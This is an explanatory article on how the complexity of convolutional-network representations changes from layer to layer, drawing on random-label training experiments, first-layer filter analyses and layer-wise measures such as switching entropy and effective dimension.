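# How the complexity of representations changes from layer to layer in convolutional networks

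## Convolutional networks, layers and the random-label test

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns a grid of numbers, most often an image, into an output such as a class label. It does this in a series of steps called layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it. The numbers that a layer outputs for a given image are that layer's representation of the image. Researchers have long studied how these representations change between the first layer and the last. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that replace the correct training labels with random ones, which the network can only memorise.

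### One image through a small network

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for this work, contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as airplane, cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes of 600 images each.

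CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes for a Stanford course, follows such an image through a network small enough to check by hand. The network begins with a convolutional layer, which uses a filter made of a small block of weights, say 5 wide, 5 high and 3 deep to match the three colours. This filter has 75 weights, plus one constant called the bias. The layer places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, and adds up the products and the bias. Then it shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats. For an image of width W, a filter of width F, a border of P zeros on each side and a step of S pixels, the filter has (W − F + 2P)/S + 1 positions across the image. With a border of 2 and a step of 1, that is (32 − 5 + 4)/1 + 1 = 32, so the filter produces a 32 × 32 grid, with large values wherever the image resembles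 the filter's pattern. In a first layer, that pattern might be an edge at some angle or a blotch of colour.

Each filter produces its own grid, called a channel, so twelve filters turn the image into 32 × 32 × 12 = 12,288 numbers. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, the layer needs only 12 × 76 = 912 parameters. With separate weights for every output, it would need 933,888. Weight sharing is based on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in another.

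A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so each unit is either off or on for a given image. Pooling shrinks the grids, typically by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which leaves 16 × 16 × 12 numbers. The final step is a fully connected layer, in which every output has a weight for every incoming number. This layer has 30,730 parameters and produces ten scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts all 31,642 parameters in small steps to raise the score of the label attached to each training image.

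Practical networks stack many more convolutional layers. Each layer combines neighbouring outputs of the previous one, so a unit far from the input responds to a large region of the image. VGG, a family of networks from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, is a plain stack; VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers and 3 fully connected ones. ResNet, the residual network, adds shortcuts that carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. This difference matters when studying a single layer, because in a plain stack everything the later layers receive has passed through that layer.

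*Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) describes the usual intuition that a convolutional network represents edges and textures first, then less local and more abstract features, and finally the class scores. It proposes replacing this intuition with numbers by measuring a property of the representation at every layer and tracking how it changes with depth. The resulting curve is a layer profile.

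### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, borrowed the idea of a randomisation test from statistics. They trained the same network design twice, once on the true data and once on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. The images, learning-rate schedule and other settings stayed the same. Each image kept its random label throughout training, so the network had a fixed label to fit, but nothing in the image helped predict it.

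The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 of networks trained without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Inception and AlexNet, used here in reduced versions, are convolutional networks, and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) have only fully connected layers.

| Network | Parameters | True labels, training / test | Random labels, training / test |
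|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. Without being tuned for random labels, the network reached 95.20% training accuracy on them. Training took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. With weight decay, AlexNet did not converge on random labels, although Inception and the MLPs still did.

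In hindsight, it is not surprising that the networks had the capacity to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n inputs of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is 103,072 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiment showed that ordinary training finds them.

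For the study of layers, the value of the design lies in what it removes. A network trained on true labels can get a training image right because the image shares features with others of its class, or because the network has fitted details peculiar to that image, and training accuracy does not tell the two apart. With random labels, no shared feature predicts the label, so a correct answer on a training image has to come from memorisation, and test accuracy duly sits at the 10% of blind guessing. Everything else is equal. If a random-label network and a true-label network of the same design differ systematically at some layer, the labels are the reason. (Zhang and colleagues had a different target, the classical measures of a model's flexibility, such as Rademacher complexity, which cannot explain good test results if the same model fits noise.)

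When Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random pixels, the networks began to converge sooner than they did with real images and random labels. They suggest that this may be because noise images lie further apart from one another than photographs from the same class do, which makes it easier to attach arbitrary labels to them. With random labels on real images, the layers therefore have to separate pictures that look alike, which true labels do not require.

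Zhang and colleagues also tried mixtures of good and bad labels, which are common in real datasets. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of label noise, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the noise increased. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before accuracy on the training set was high, then fell as the network fitted the noise. The networks learned patterns shared by many images first and memorised afterwards.

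Arpit and colleagues also measured how complex the learned function was, using the fraction of images that a tiny change of pixels would push into another class. That fraction rose sharply as training moved from learning the real patterns to fitting the noise. They also trained MLPs for a single pass over the data from 100 random starts. With real data, some images were classified correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run, as one would expect if some images fit the common patterns better. With noise in place of images, the differences were no larger than chance would give. Random labels on real images fell in between, with more variation than chance would give, which Arpit and colleagues took as a sign that even these networks make some use of shared patterns in the images. So although a random-label network memorises its labels, some parts of it may not be memorising.

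The accuracy curves of Arpit and colleagues describe the network as a whole, so they show when it learns patterns and noise, but not whether the early layers learn the patterns and the deeper ones the noise.

### What memorising costs in bits

Fitting N labels drawn at random from K classes means singling out one of K^N possible sequences, which takes log₂(K^N) = N log₂ K bits. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with 50,000 images and 10 classes, this is 50,000 × 3.32, or about 166,000 bits. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but 100 classes, so its labels take about 332,000 bits.

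*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) proves by a counting argument that no encoding is likely to compress random labels by more than a few bits. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, and each can output only one sequence of labels. A random labelling of N images with K classes therefore needs at least N log₂ K − δ − 1 bits with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ), whatever the method and even if the program has access to the images. With δ = 20, the chance of saving more than 21 bits out of 166,000 is below one in a million.

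True labels can be encoded in far fewer bits than random ones. Blier and Ollivier imagine a sender who has the images and labels, and a receiver who has only the images. The sender transmits the first few labels as they are. Both parties train identical networks on them and use the predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits, then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The sender doesn't have to transmit the network, because the receiver can rebuild it. With a VGG-style network, the labels for the whole CIFAR-10 training set took 45,300 bits, 27% of the number needed to list them directly. The 73% saving comes from shared patterns, which random labels lack.

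Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, express the contrast as a trade-off. Let S(t) be the lowest loss, in bits, that a model can reach on the training labels if its description takes up at most t bits. For N random labels from K classes, S(t) ≈ N log₂ K − t, so each bit added to the model reduces the loss by one bit, the worst possible rate. On real data the first bits reduce the loss much faster, until the model has captured the shared structure and has to memorise the remaining examples one by one at that same worst rate. In their terms, random labels are a complex memorisation task and a trivial learning task. Blier and Ollivier saw this in practice when they trained a small fully connected network on MNIST under an objective that penalises information in the weights. With random labels the weights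 ended up holding no information, since memorising would have added as many bits to the weights as it removed from the loss.

Ordinary training imposes no such penalty. A network that returns all 50,000 random labels when given the images must hold about 166,000 bits in its weights, because it is a description of those labels. At 32 bits per weight, the Inception model in the table can hold about 53 million bits, so the labels need only about a tenth of a bit per weight. The total alone does not determine which layers store them. In a small network, however, some layers are too small to store all the labels. The convolutional layer with 912 parameters holds at most 29,184 bits, less than a fifth of what the labels require, even if it stores nothing else.

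### Two claims about the layers

In any plain stack of layers, if two images produce identical numbers at some layer, no later layer can give them different labels. The early layers therefore have to keep the training images distinguishable, even if they hold no information about the labels.

Two claims recur in the literature. One is that early layers reflect the structure of the input regardless of the labels, and the other is that deeper layers account for most of the fitting to labels, including random ones. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) tries to explain a version of each: why first-layer filters seem to encode useful structure even after training on random labels, and how earlier layers come to generalise while later ones specialise. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), considers it reasonable to infer that memorisation takes place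 in the last layer or the last few, but cites later work by Maini and colleagues against this.

The two claims tend to appear together, but neither implies the other. The first-layer filters could be the same under both labellings even if the memorising happened in the middle layers. Or the deeper layers could do most of the fitting even if the labels still affected the layers near the input.

The second claim could also be trivially true if training on random labels left the hidden layers (those between input and output) no better than random ones and the output layer did all the fitting. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) found that representations learned from entirely random labels carry information about the labels and are not equivalent to random features. So the hidden layers do take part in the fitting, but how much each contributes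 is still open.

### What "complexity" refers to

Comparing layers requires a measure of complexity, and "complexity" can refer to at least three things. The first is the complexity of the inputs. Photographs, for example, vary more than pictures of digits, and relabelling them doesn't change this. The second is the complexity of a representation, such as how many directions its values spread over or how many on/off patterns its units show. Computing these quantities doesn't require labels. The third is the complexity of the mapping from the representation to the label, meaning how hard it still is to get from the values at a given layer to the right class.

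A true-label and a random-label network receive the same raw pixels, so the first two kinds of complexity are identical at the input. The third kind differs by a factor of more than three, at 45,300 bits for the true labels and 166,000 for the random ones. *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning* (2022) tracked this third kind through a trained network by measuring how difficult the classification problem is before and after each layer. The difficulty generally fell from layer to layer, and it fell faster for the training images than for the test images, which suggests that part of the simplification is specific to the training images.

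The bit count applies to the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that research on compression in the weights and research on compression in representations have developed separately. They recall the example of an encoder that has memorised the training set even though its output looks simple by a standard measure. Suppose that one layer outputs, for each training image, the random label assigned to it. Its representation takes only ten values, yet the weights up to that layer contain all 166,000 bits. A low value in a layer profile therefore does not prove that the network has memorised little by that depth.

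"Capacity" is especially easy to misread because papers define it differently. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean roughly how much arbitrary information a network can fit. Arpit and colleagues define effective capacity as the set of functions that a given training procedure can reach on at least one dataset, so it is a property of the procedure and not of any one trained network. *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021) computes conceptual capacity for the trained network and finds it larger after training on random labels than on true ones, in every comparison with VGG16 and ResNet101 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Manifold capacity, which comes from the study of how classes separate, is high when a linear boundary can easily divide the classes. A drop in conceptual capacity therefore suggests a simpler network, whereas a drop in manifold capacity suggests that the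 classes are harder to separate.

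## What the early layers learn, whichever labels are given

A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer sees one patch of the image at a time. Each patch consists of 27 numbers (nine pixels in three colours), which give almost no information about whether the image shows a ship or a truck. At this scale the true labels are nearly as arbitrary as random ones, and the patches are the same under either labelling. The first layer should therefore be the most likely to learn a representation that depends only on the inputs.

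### How trained filters come to share the patches' axes

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Hartmut Maennel and colleagues at Google describe both patches and filters with covariance matrices. The patch matrix, Σ_x, records how much each of the 27 numbers varies and how much each pair varies together. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of patches along which the variation is uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so these variances are very unequal. For 5 × 5 patches from CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue is 12.3, the second 1.45 and the twelfth 0.096. The first direction is roughly the overall brightness of the patch, and the later ones are increasingly fine patterns.

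A filter has 27 weights, so it is a point in the same space, and the filters from many training runs have a covariance matrix of their own, Σ_w. Before training, the weights vary equally in every direction. Maennel and colleagues proved that after training on random labels, the filters average to zero and Σ_w is aligned with Σ_x. This means that every eigenvector of Σ_x is also an eigenvector of Σ_w. (If several directions have exactly the same variance in the data, the filters must also have equal variance in all of them.)

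The proof makes three assumptions. The patches follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and, in a convolutional layer, are independent and do not overlap. The initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as a standard Gaussian. The labels are independent of the images. The result holds for any number of classes, design of the later layers, learning rate and length of training.

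The argument relies on a symmetry of the first layer, which uses a patch x and a filter w only through their product w · x. Reflecting all patches and all filters in the same mirror leaves every product unchanged, and therefore the loss too. Gradient descent then changes the reflected filters by the mirror image of the original change, so training ends with the mirror image of the original filters. One such reflection flips the sign of the component along one eigenvector of Σ_x. Gaussian patches have the same distribution after this flip, the starting weights have no preferred direction, and random labels are as likely to go with the flipped patches as with the originals. Every training run therefore has an equally likely mirror-image run. Averaged over the two, any correlation between the filters' flipped component and their other components cancels.

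A two-pixel example shows why the filter covariance Σ_w has the same eigenvectors as the patch covariance Σ_x. Suppose a patch has two grey pixels, each with variance 5, and their covariance is 4, so Σ_x has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvectors are the brightness direction (1, 1)/√2, with variance 9, and the edge direction (1, −1)/√2, with variance 1. If training takes a filter to brightness component a = 1.2 and edge component b = 0.9, an equally likely run ends at a = 1.2 and b = −0.9, because swapping the two pixels in every patch flips the edge component and leaves Σ_x unchanged. The products ab are 1.08 and −1.08, which average to zero, so brightness and edge are uncorrelated in the filters and are the eigenvectors of Σ_w.

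If the label depended on the patch, so that a brighter left pixel meant "ship", the swapped run would no longer be equally likely and the cancellation could fail. The argument also requires an optimiser that treats all directions alike. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, does not do this in its usual form, because it rescales the step for each weight separately, which depends on the choice of coordinates. The argument therefore does not apply to Adam as it stands, although Maennel and colleagues list it among the methods their proof covers.

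Symmetry fixes the axes of Σ_w but not the variance along them. A function f describes this variance by mapping the standard deviation σ_i of the patches along an eigenvector v_i to the standard deviation τ_i of the filters along it, where τ_i² = v_iᵀ Σ_w v_i. If the filters in the example end up with variance 2 along a and 4 along b, then f(3) = 1.41 and f(1) = 2. Σ_w then has the rows (3, −1) and (−1, 3), so the two weights tend to have opposite signs and the filters respond more to edges than to brightness. For real 3 × 3 patches, f reduces the 378 separate entries of Σ_w to 27 numbers.

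On synthetic Gaussian data, f first rises and then falls, though in some settings it only rises or only falls. On CIFAR-10 the curve has a similar but rougher shape, under both true and random labels. Maennel and colleagues traced the roughness by making artificial data more realistic one step at a time. When they shuffled real patches between images, the curve stayed nearly smooth. When they used whole images, it became rougher, and more so as the patches overlapped more, so the main cause is that neighbouring patches resemble each other.

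The alignment also holds approximately on real images. In a small network with 256 filters, a misalignment score that is zero for perfect alignment stayed much lower throughout training than the score for a random set of axes, again under both kinds of labels. The evidence is best for the strongest directions. When Maennel and colleagues compared the filters of two groups of 30 networks trained on random labels, the leading eigenvectors of the two groups had an inner product of 0.974 (1 would mean identical). For the eleventh pair it was only 0.598, but the weaker directions are hard to measure with 1,920 filters per group.

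### Replacing training on random labels with a calculation

If covariance is all that matters in the trained first layer, random filters with the same covariance should be just as useful. Maennel and colleagues tested this on a network with one convolutional and one hidden fully connected layer. They pre-trained it on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then trained it on 10,000 other images. In a second version, they discarded the pre-trained filters and drew new ones from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Both versions learned the new images faster than a network trained from scratch, and by the same margin within measurement error. This was true whether the new labels were true or random. (Pre-training also enlarges the weights, which acts like a higher learning rate, so the comparison used weights scaled back to their starting size.)

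The covariance in that test still came from a trained network. In a further experiment, Maennel and colleagues used no random labels. For a network with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each, they computed the 16 leading eigenvectors of the image patches, multiplied each by a hand-chosen scale that roughly follows the rise and fall of f, and used the results as first-layer filters. They then passed the images through this layer, computed the leading eigenvectors of the output patches (now 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 numbers each), and built the second layer from those, then the third in the same way. In a variant, they drew the filters at random from a distribution with equal variance along the 16 leading eigenvectors and none in other directions.

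The table gives training and test accuracy in per cent after further training on 20,000 images with true labels. The columns show how many convolutional layers started from the special filters instead of ordinary random ones.

| Starting filters | Training steps | None | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading eigenvectors | 100 | 31 / 31 | 34 / 33 | 38 / 37 | 41 / 40 |
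| Random draws | 100 | 31 / 31 | 29 / 29 | 37 / 36 | 41 / 40 |
| Pre-trained on random labels | 100 | 31 / 31 | 37 / 34 | 39 / 37 | 41 / 39 |
| Leading eigenvectors | 1,000 | 58 / 53 | 61 / 55 | 67 / 56 | 68 / 56 |
| Random draws | 1,000 | 58 / 53 | 57 / 54 | 62 / 54 | 69 / 56 |
| Pre-trained on random labels | 1,000 | 58 / 53 | 70 / 51 | 75 / 53 | 78 / 57 |

When filters computed from the images alone were used in all three layers, they matched pre-training after 100 steps and nearly matched it in test accuracy after 1,000. Random draws in the first layer alone gave no clear benefit. The choice of directions matters a great deal. When the 16 trailing eigenvectors replaced the leading ones, accuracy after 100 steps was about 15%, half that of ordinary initialization.

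The match is incomplete, however. After 1,000 steps, the pre-trained network fits 78% of its training images, while the one built from eigenvectors fits 68%. So pre-training on random labels gives the weights some property that speeds up fitting and that the eigenvector calculation does not reproduce. The proof covers only the first layer, so the evidence for the second and third is entirely experimental.

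### When pre-training on random labels helps and when it harms

The same kind of pre-training can also slow later training. Maennel and colleagues pre-trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then trained it on 25,000 other images. The second stage was faster than training from scratch when the first stage used five random classes, but slower when it used 50 random classes and slightly larger starting weights. In both cases, the final test accuracy on true labels was lower than without pre-training.

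They traced the slowdown to the later layers. During pre-training, the ReLU units there responded to fewer and fewer images. When the new task began, many of them abruptly started to output zero for every image and did not recover. Such a unit passes no gradient back to its weights, so it cannot adapt. In the version that sped up, the units remained active. Wider layers leave more working units, and in a smaller network, widening the fully connected layer from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the harm.

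Pre-training on random labels often sped up later training and rarely slowed it across more than 3,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Transferring more layers generally helped more. The most consistent gains came from ResNet18 on ImageNet, and in one of the two sets of ImageNet experiments no other design gained. The ResNet18 gains are also the least conclusive. Maennel and colleagues did not scale the ResNet weights back after pre-training, so part of the gain may come from larger weights.

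These results agree with both claims, that what transfers comes at least partly from input statistics and that what interferes arises mostly in the later layers. But a silent unit shows only that a layer has become specialised, not that it stores the random labels.

### The energy profile of the first layer

Alignment allows many different filter banks, since it leaves f open. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured what amounts to f in individual networks and then derived a formula for it. For K filters w_1, …, w_K and the patch eigenvectors u_i, their energy profile has the components

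e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k · u_i)².

In photographs, the eigenvectors correspond closely to spatial frequencies, from smooth shading to fine detail, so the profile shows which level of detail the layer responds to most. The profile is nearly flat for untrained filters and peaks at intermediate frequencies after training. The table gives correlations between profiles, mostly for VGG11, on the two CIFAR datasets and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs.

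| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random starts, true labels | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18, true labels | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| True labels and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Random labels and untrained | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

So training moves the first layer far from its starting point, and to nearly the same place under both labellings. The labels have some effect, because the 0.90 between labellings is lower than the 0.99 between two random starts. But replacing every label changes the profile less than switching from VGG11 to ResNet18 does.

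To explain the shape, Chowers and Weiss analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has one layer of filters and no ReLU, and its output is the average response over all filters and positions. Let λ_i² be the variance of the patches along u_i, η the learning rate and t the number of training steps. Under gradient descent on the squared error, the average filter's component along each eigenvector changes independently of the others:

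w_i(t) = w_i(t − 1) − η(λ_i² w_i(t − 1) − b_i).

Here b_i is the average product of the label and the patch's component along u_i. Starting from zero, the steps add up to a geometric series:

w_i(t) = b_i (1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t) / λ_i².

If the labels have nothing to do with the patches, b_i would be zero in an infinitely large dataset. In a finite one, chance correlations remain, and their typical size is proportional to λ_i. Up to a constant factor and a small remnant of the starting weights, the energy profile is then

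e_i ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t) / λ_i.

The labels no longer appear in the formula. They still drive the learning, since the filters would not grow without the chance correlations, but the patches determine the pattern of growth. Early in training, e_i is roughly proportional to λ_i, so the filters favour the directions in which patches vary most. As t grows, e_i approaches a multiple of 1/λ_i. The response is then whitened, meaning that it has the same variance in every direction and that responses at different positions are uncorrelated.

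In the two-pixel example, λ is 3 for brightness and 1 for the edge. With η = 0.1, the formula gives 0.30 for brightness and 0.10 for the edge after one step, 0.33 and 0.41 after five, and 0.33 and 1 in the limit. Brightness is ahead at first, and then the edge overtakes it. At any fixed time after the first step, the formula's value rises and then falls as λ increases. Maennel and colleagues had found this shape for f but could explain it only informally.

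The formula describes the first layers of ordinary networks well, even though these networks have many layers and ReLUs. With the best-fitting t, Chowers and Weiss obtained correlations of 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 for five ImageNet models, compared with 0.1 for untrained filters. Because t was fitted, these results test the shape of the profile but not the number of steps. A separate measurement of the correlation between colours ten pixels apart also supports the formula. This correlation is above 0.5 in raw images, and random filters barely change it. Trained filters reduce it to about 0.2, and full whitening would reduce it to zero.

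The explanation requires that labels be unrelated to the individual patch components. Chowers and Weiss found correlations near zero for every class and component in CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To break this condition, they ranked all CIFAR-10 images by how strongly their patches vary along the 15th eigenvector, cut the ranking into ten equal classes and trained on those classes. The resulting profile had a correlation of about zero with the random-label profile. So what the first layer learns does not depend on labels such as "ship" and "truck", but it does depend on labels that patch statistics can predict.

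### A random first layer can work just as well

Usefulness for recognising objects does not seem to explain why networks arrive at the same first layer. The random-label result already suggests this, since no particular frequencies should help with arbitrary classes. Chowers and Weiss also tested the explanation directly by freezing the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and training only the rest on CIFAR-10. In deep networks, this made almost no difference to loss or accuracy, on training or validation images. The shallower the network, the more difference it made.

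The later layers evidently compensate. This is plausible because 64 random filters applied to patches of 27 numbers discard very little information, so later layers can still extract what the task requires. The statistics of the patches lead gradient descent to shape the first-layer filters in the same way each time, whether or not this helps with the task. So a first-layer value that stays the same under both labellings is evidence about the images and the training method, and may have little to do with how the network reaches its answers. The control used true labels, so it doesn't show whether memorising networks can also do without trained early weights. Maini and colleagues found that neurons that matter for memorised examples are scattered across the layers.

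In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) joined the early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 to the later layers of a trained one, with a single trainable layer between them. The combined network lost little accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as long as the untrained part was only a few layers deep. They concluded that early layers behave much like a random network. Chowers and Weiss disagree, because the energy profiles of trained networks have almost no correlation with those of untrained ones.

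The two findings are compatible because they rely on different measures. Stitching tests whether later layers can use a representation after a linear adjustment, and the frozen-layer control confirms that they can use a random one. The energy profile measures the filters themselves, which training changes.

Bansal and colleagues also found that early layers were similar to random ones when compared by centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares which images lie close together in two representations, and equals 1 if the representations differ only by rotation and scale. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) used it to compare each layer with its own earlier states over 4,000 passes through the training data, continuing long after the network had fitted every training example. In a ResNet-18 trained with Adam, the first layer late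 in training was closer to its random starting state than to its state when test accuracy was highest. They saw this consistently in sufficiently wide convolutional networks trained with Adam, but not with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or in vision transformers, which process images without stacking convolutions. Further tests showed that the effect required Adam's separate rescaling of each gradient.

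That result limits where the theory applies, since both the symmetry argument and the whitening formula assume an optimiser without such rescaling. It does not show that the filters return to a flat energy profile, because CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance, and among CIFAR-10 patches the first direction has more than eight times the variance of the second. Two filter banks could therefore score as similar while differing in their response to fine detail. An earlier version of the paper gives training length as the probable reason for the disagreement with Chowers and Weiss. One of their runs stopped after 200 passes, about when the network had fitted its data. Sharon and Dar used true labels or 20% label noise, so it is unknown whether a network trained on fully random labels drifts in the same way.

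### Comparing networks beyond the first layer

Deeper layers have no fixed set of patches to compare against, so researchers compare networks with one another. Canonical correlation analysis does this for two layers that receive the same images. It finds a weighted sum of units in each layer, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one layer has no further uncorrelated sums. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) average these correlations ρ_i with weights α_i that reflect how much of the layer's output each sum accounts for. The distance between the layers is d = 1 − Σ α_i ρ_i. It is zero if an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other, so networks can be compared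 even when their individual units do not match.

Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and five with the same set of random labels. In the early layers, all the networks were equally similar, whichever labels they had. In the later layers, true-label networks were more similar to one another than random-label networks were. Two random-label networks were as different from each other as from a true-label network, even though they had memorised the same labels. At the output, the random-label networks therefore agreed on the training images, but they did not agree on test images. Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) gives the intuition that there are more ways to memorise a training set than to learn a solution that generalises.

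The agreement between early layers is weaker evidence than it seems. Before the ReLU, each of the 64 filters in these networks' first layer computes a linear function of the same 27 numbers. If each of two sets of filters covers all 27 directions, a linear map relates their outputs, so their canonical correlations are all 1, even if one set is random. The measure can therefore detect a difference in the first layer only through the effect of the ReLU, or if some filters are nearly redundant. The energy profiles are better evidence that the filters themselves agree. Morcos and colleagues suggest that networks probably need the same early feature detectors whatever the labels, but the frozen-layer control shows that deep networks can do without trained ones in the first layer.

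The divergence in later layers is better supported, because experiments on the outputs of whole networks also find it. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 to produce pictures that a VGG11 network assigned to a given class as strongly as possible. They showed these pictures to another VGG11 with a different random start, a VGG13 and a ResNet32. With true labels, all the networks gave nearly the same outputs. With random labels, the outputs differed widely, even between the two VGG11 networks. Adding weight decay or data augmentation did not change that. Under label noise, the differences grew with the share of random labels. Gu and Tresp summarise this as one way to learn and N ways to memorise. Their method relies on generated pictures and does not show where in the network the differences arise.

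In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks with different random starts on each of three versions of CIFAR-10: true labels, one fixed set of random labels, and random pixels in place of images. By the end of training, the random-label networks' predictions agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On ordinary test images, their predictions increasingly diverged during training, even as each network's confidence rose. Across random starts, the predictions for a given test image were spread evenly over the ten classes.

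The networks' disagreement on new images rules out a simple account of memorisation, in which each network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image and all networks measure similarity in the same way. If the networks' first layers have nearly the same energy profile, as the work on VGG11 suggests, the disagreement must come from deeper layers or from details of the filters that the profile does not capture.

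The networks do not store each image separately either. Attri and Guth measured how many passes a network needs to reach 95% training accuracy on n images, and found that a + b/n fits the results well. For random labels, this is about 59 passes with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000, so each image needs fewer presentations when the network has more unrelated images to memorise. The edges and textures that all photographs share, and that early layers pick up under any labels, do not seem to explain this. Random pixels have no such features, yet they gave almost the same b when batch size and learning rate were held constant.

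## Measuring complexity by neuron switching and by the spread of activations

The comparisons so far required either a fixed set of image patches, for the first layer, or a second network, for the deeper ones. Profiling a network layer by layer requires a measure that can be computed from that network alone, at any depth, and preferably without labels. Janik and Witaszczyk propose two such measures in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*. Switching entropy measures how varied the on/off patterns of a layer's units are. Effective dimension measures how many directions the layer's output spreads across. Either can be high for reasons unrelated to memorisation, so their exact definitions matter.

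### Switching entropy

Let z be 1 when a ReLU unit is on, meaning that the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and 0 when it is off. For each input, a layer with C units has a pattern (z_1, …, z_C), and over a dataset each pattern z occurs with some frequency p(z). The switching entropy, in bits, is

H(z_1, …, z_C) = − Σ_z p(z) log₂ p(z).

The entropy H is zero if every input produces the same pattern. The units that are on then pass their sums along unchanged and the others could be deleted, so the layer is a linear map on this dataset. Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one, so such a layer adds no depth to the computation. H reaches its maximum of C bits when all 2^C patterns are equally common. Janik and Witaszczyk therefore use H to measure how nonlinear the computation is. They started from circuit complexity, which counts the elementary operations that a computation requires.

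Suppose a layer has four units, and three equally common inputs produce the patterns 1100, 0011 and 1111. The switching entropy is then H = log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Each unit is on for two of the three inputs, which gives it an entropy of 0.92 bits, so four independent units of this kind would have 3.67 bits in total. The difference of 2.09 bits is called the total correlation. It arises because the first two units always switch together, and so do the last two. A layer can therefore have a low switching entropy even if each of its units switches often.

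Counting patterns works for four units but not for 64, which have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns. The chain rule of entropy instead splits H into the uncertainty about the first unit, plus the uncertainty about the second once the first is known, and so on. A classifier that predicts each unit from the ones before it gives an upper estimate of each term.

The measure uses only the sign of the sum, so it is sensitive to each unit's threshold. If the sum follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the unit is on half the time and contributes up to 1 bit. If training lowers its bias by two standard deviations, the unit is on for 2.3% of inputs and contributes at most 0.16 bits, even though its filter hasn't changed. In an untrained layer with zero biases, every unit is on half the time if the inputs are positive as often as negative, so a high value doesn't show that a layer has learned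 anything.

### Effective dimension

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a layer's outputs vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Let r_i be the share of the total variance that belongs to the i-th direction. The effective dimension is

D = exp(− Σ_i r_i ln r_i).

The exponential turns an entropy into a number of directions. If n directions have equal shares and the rest have none, D is exactly n. Unequal shares give something in between, as in these cases with four directions:

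| Variance shares | Effective dimension |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.38 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.60 |
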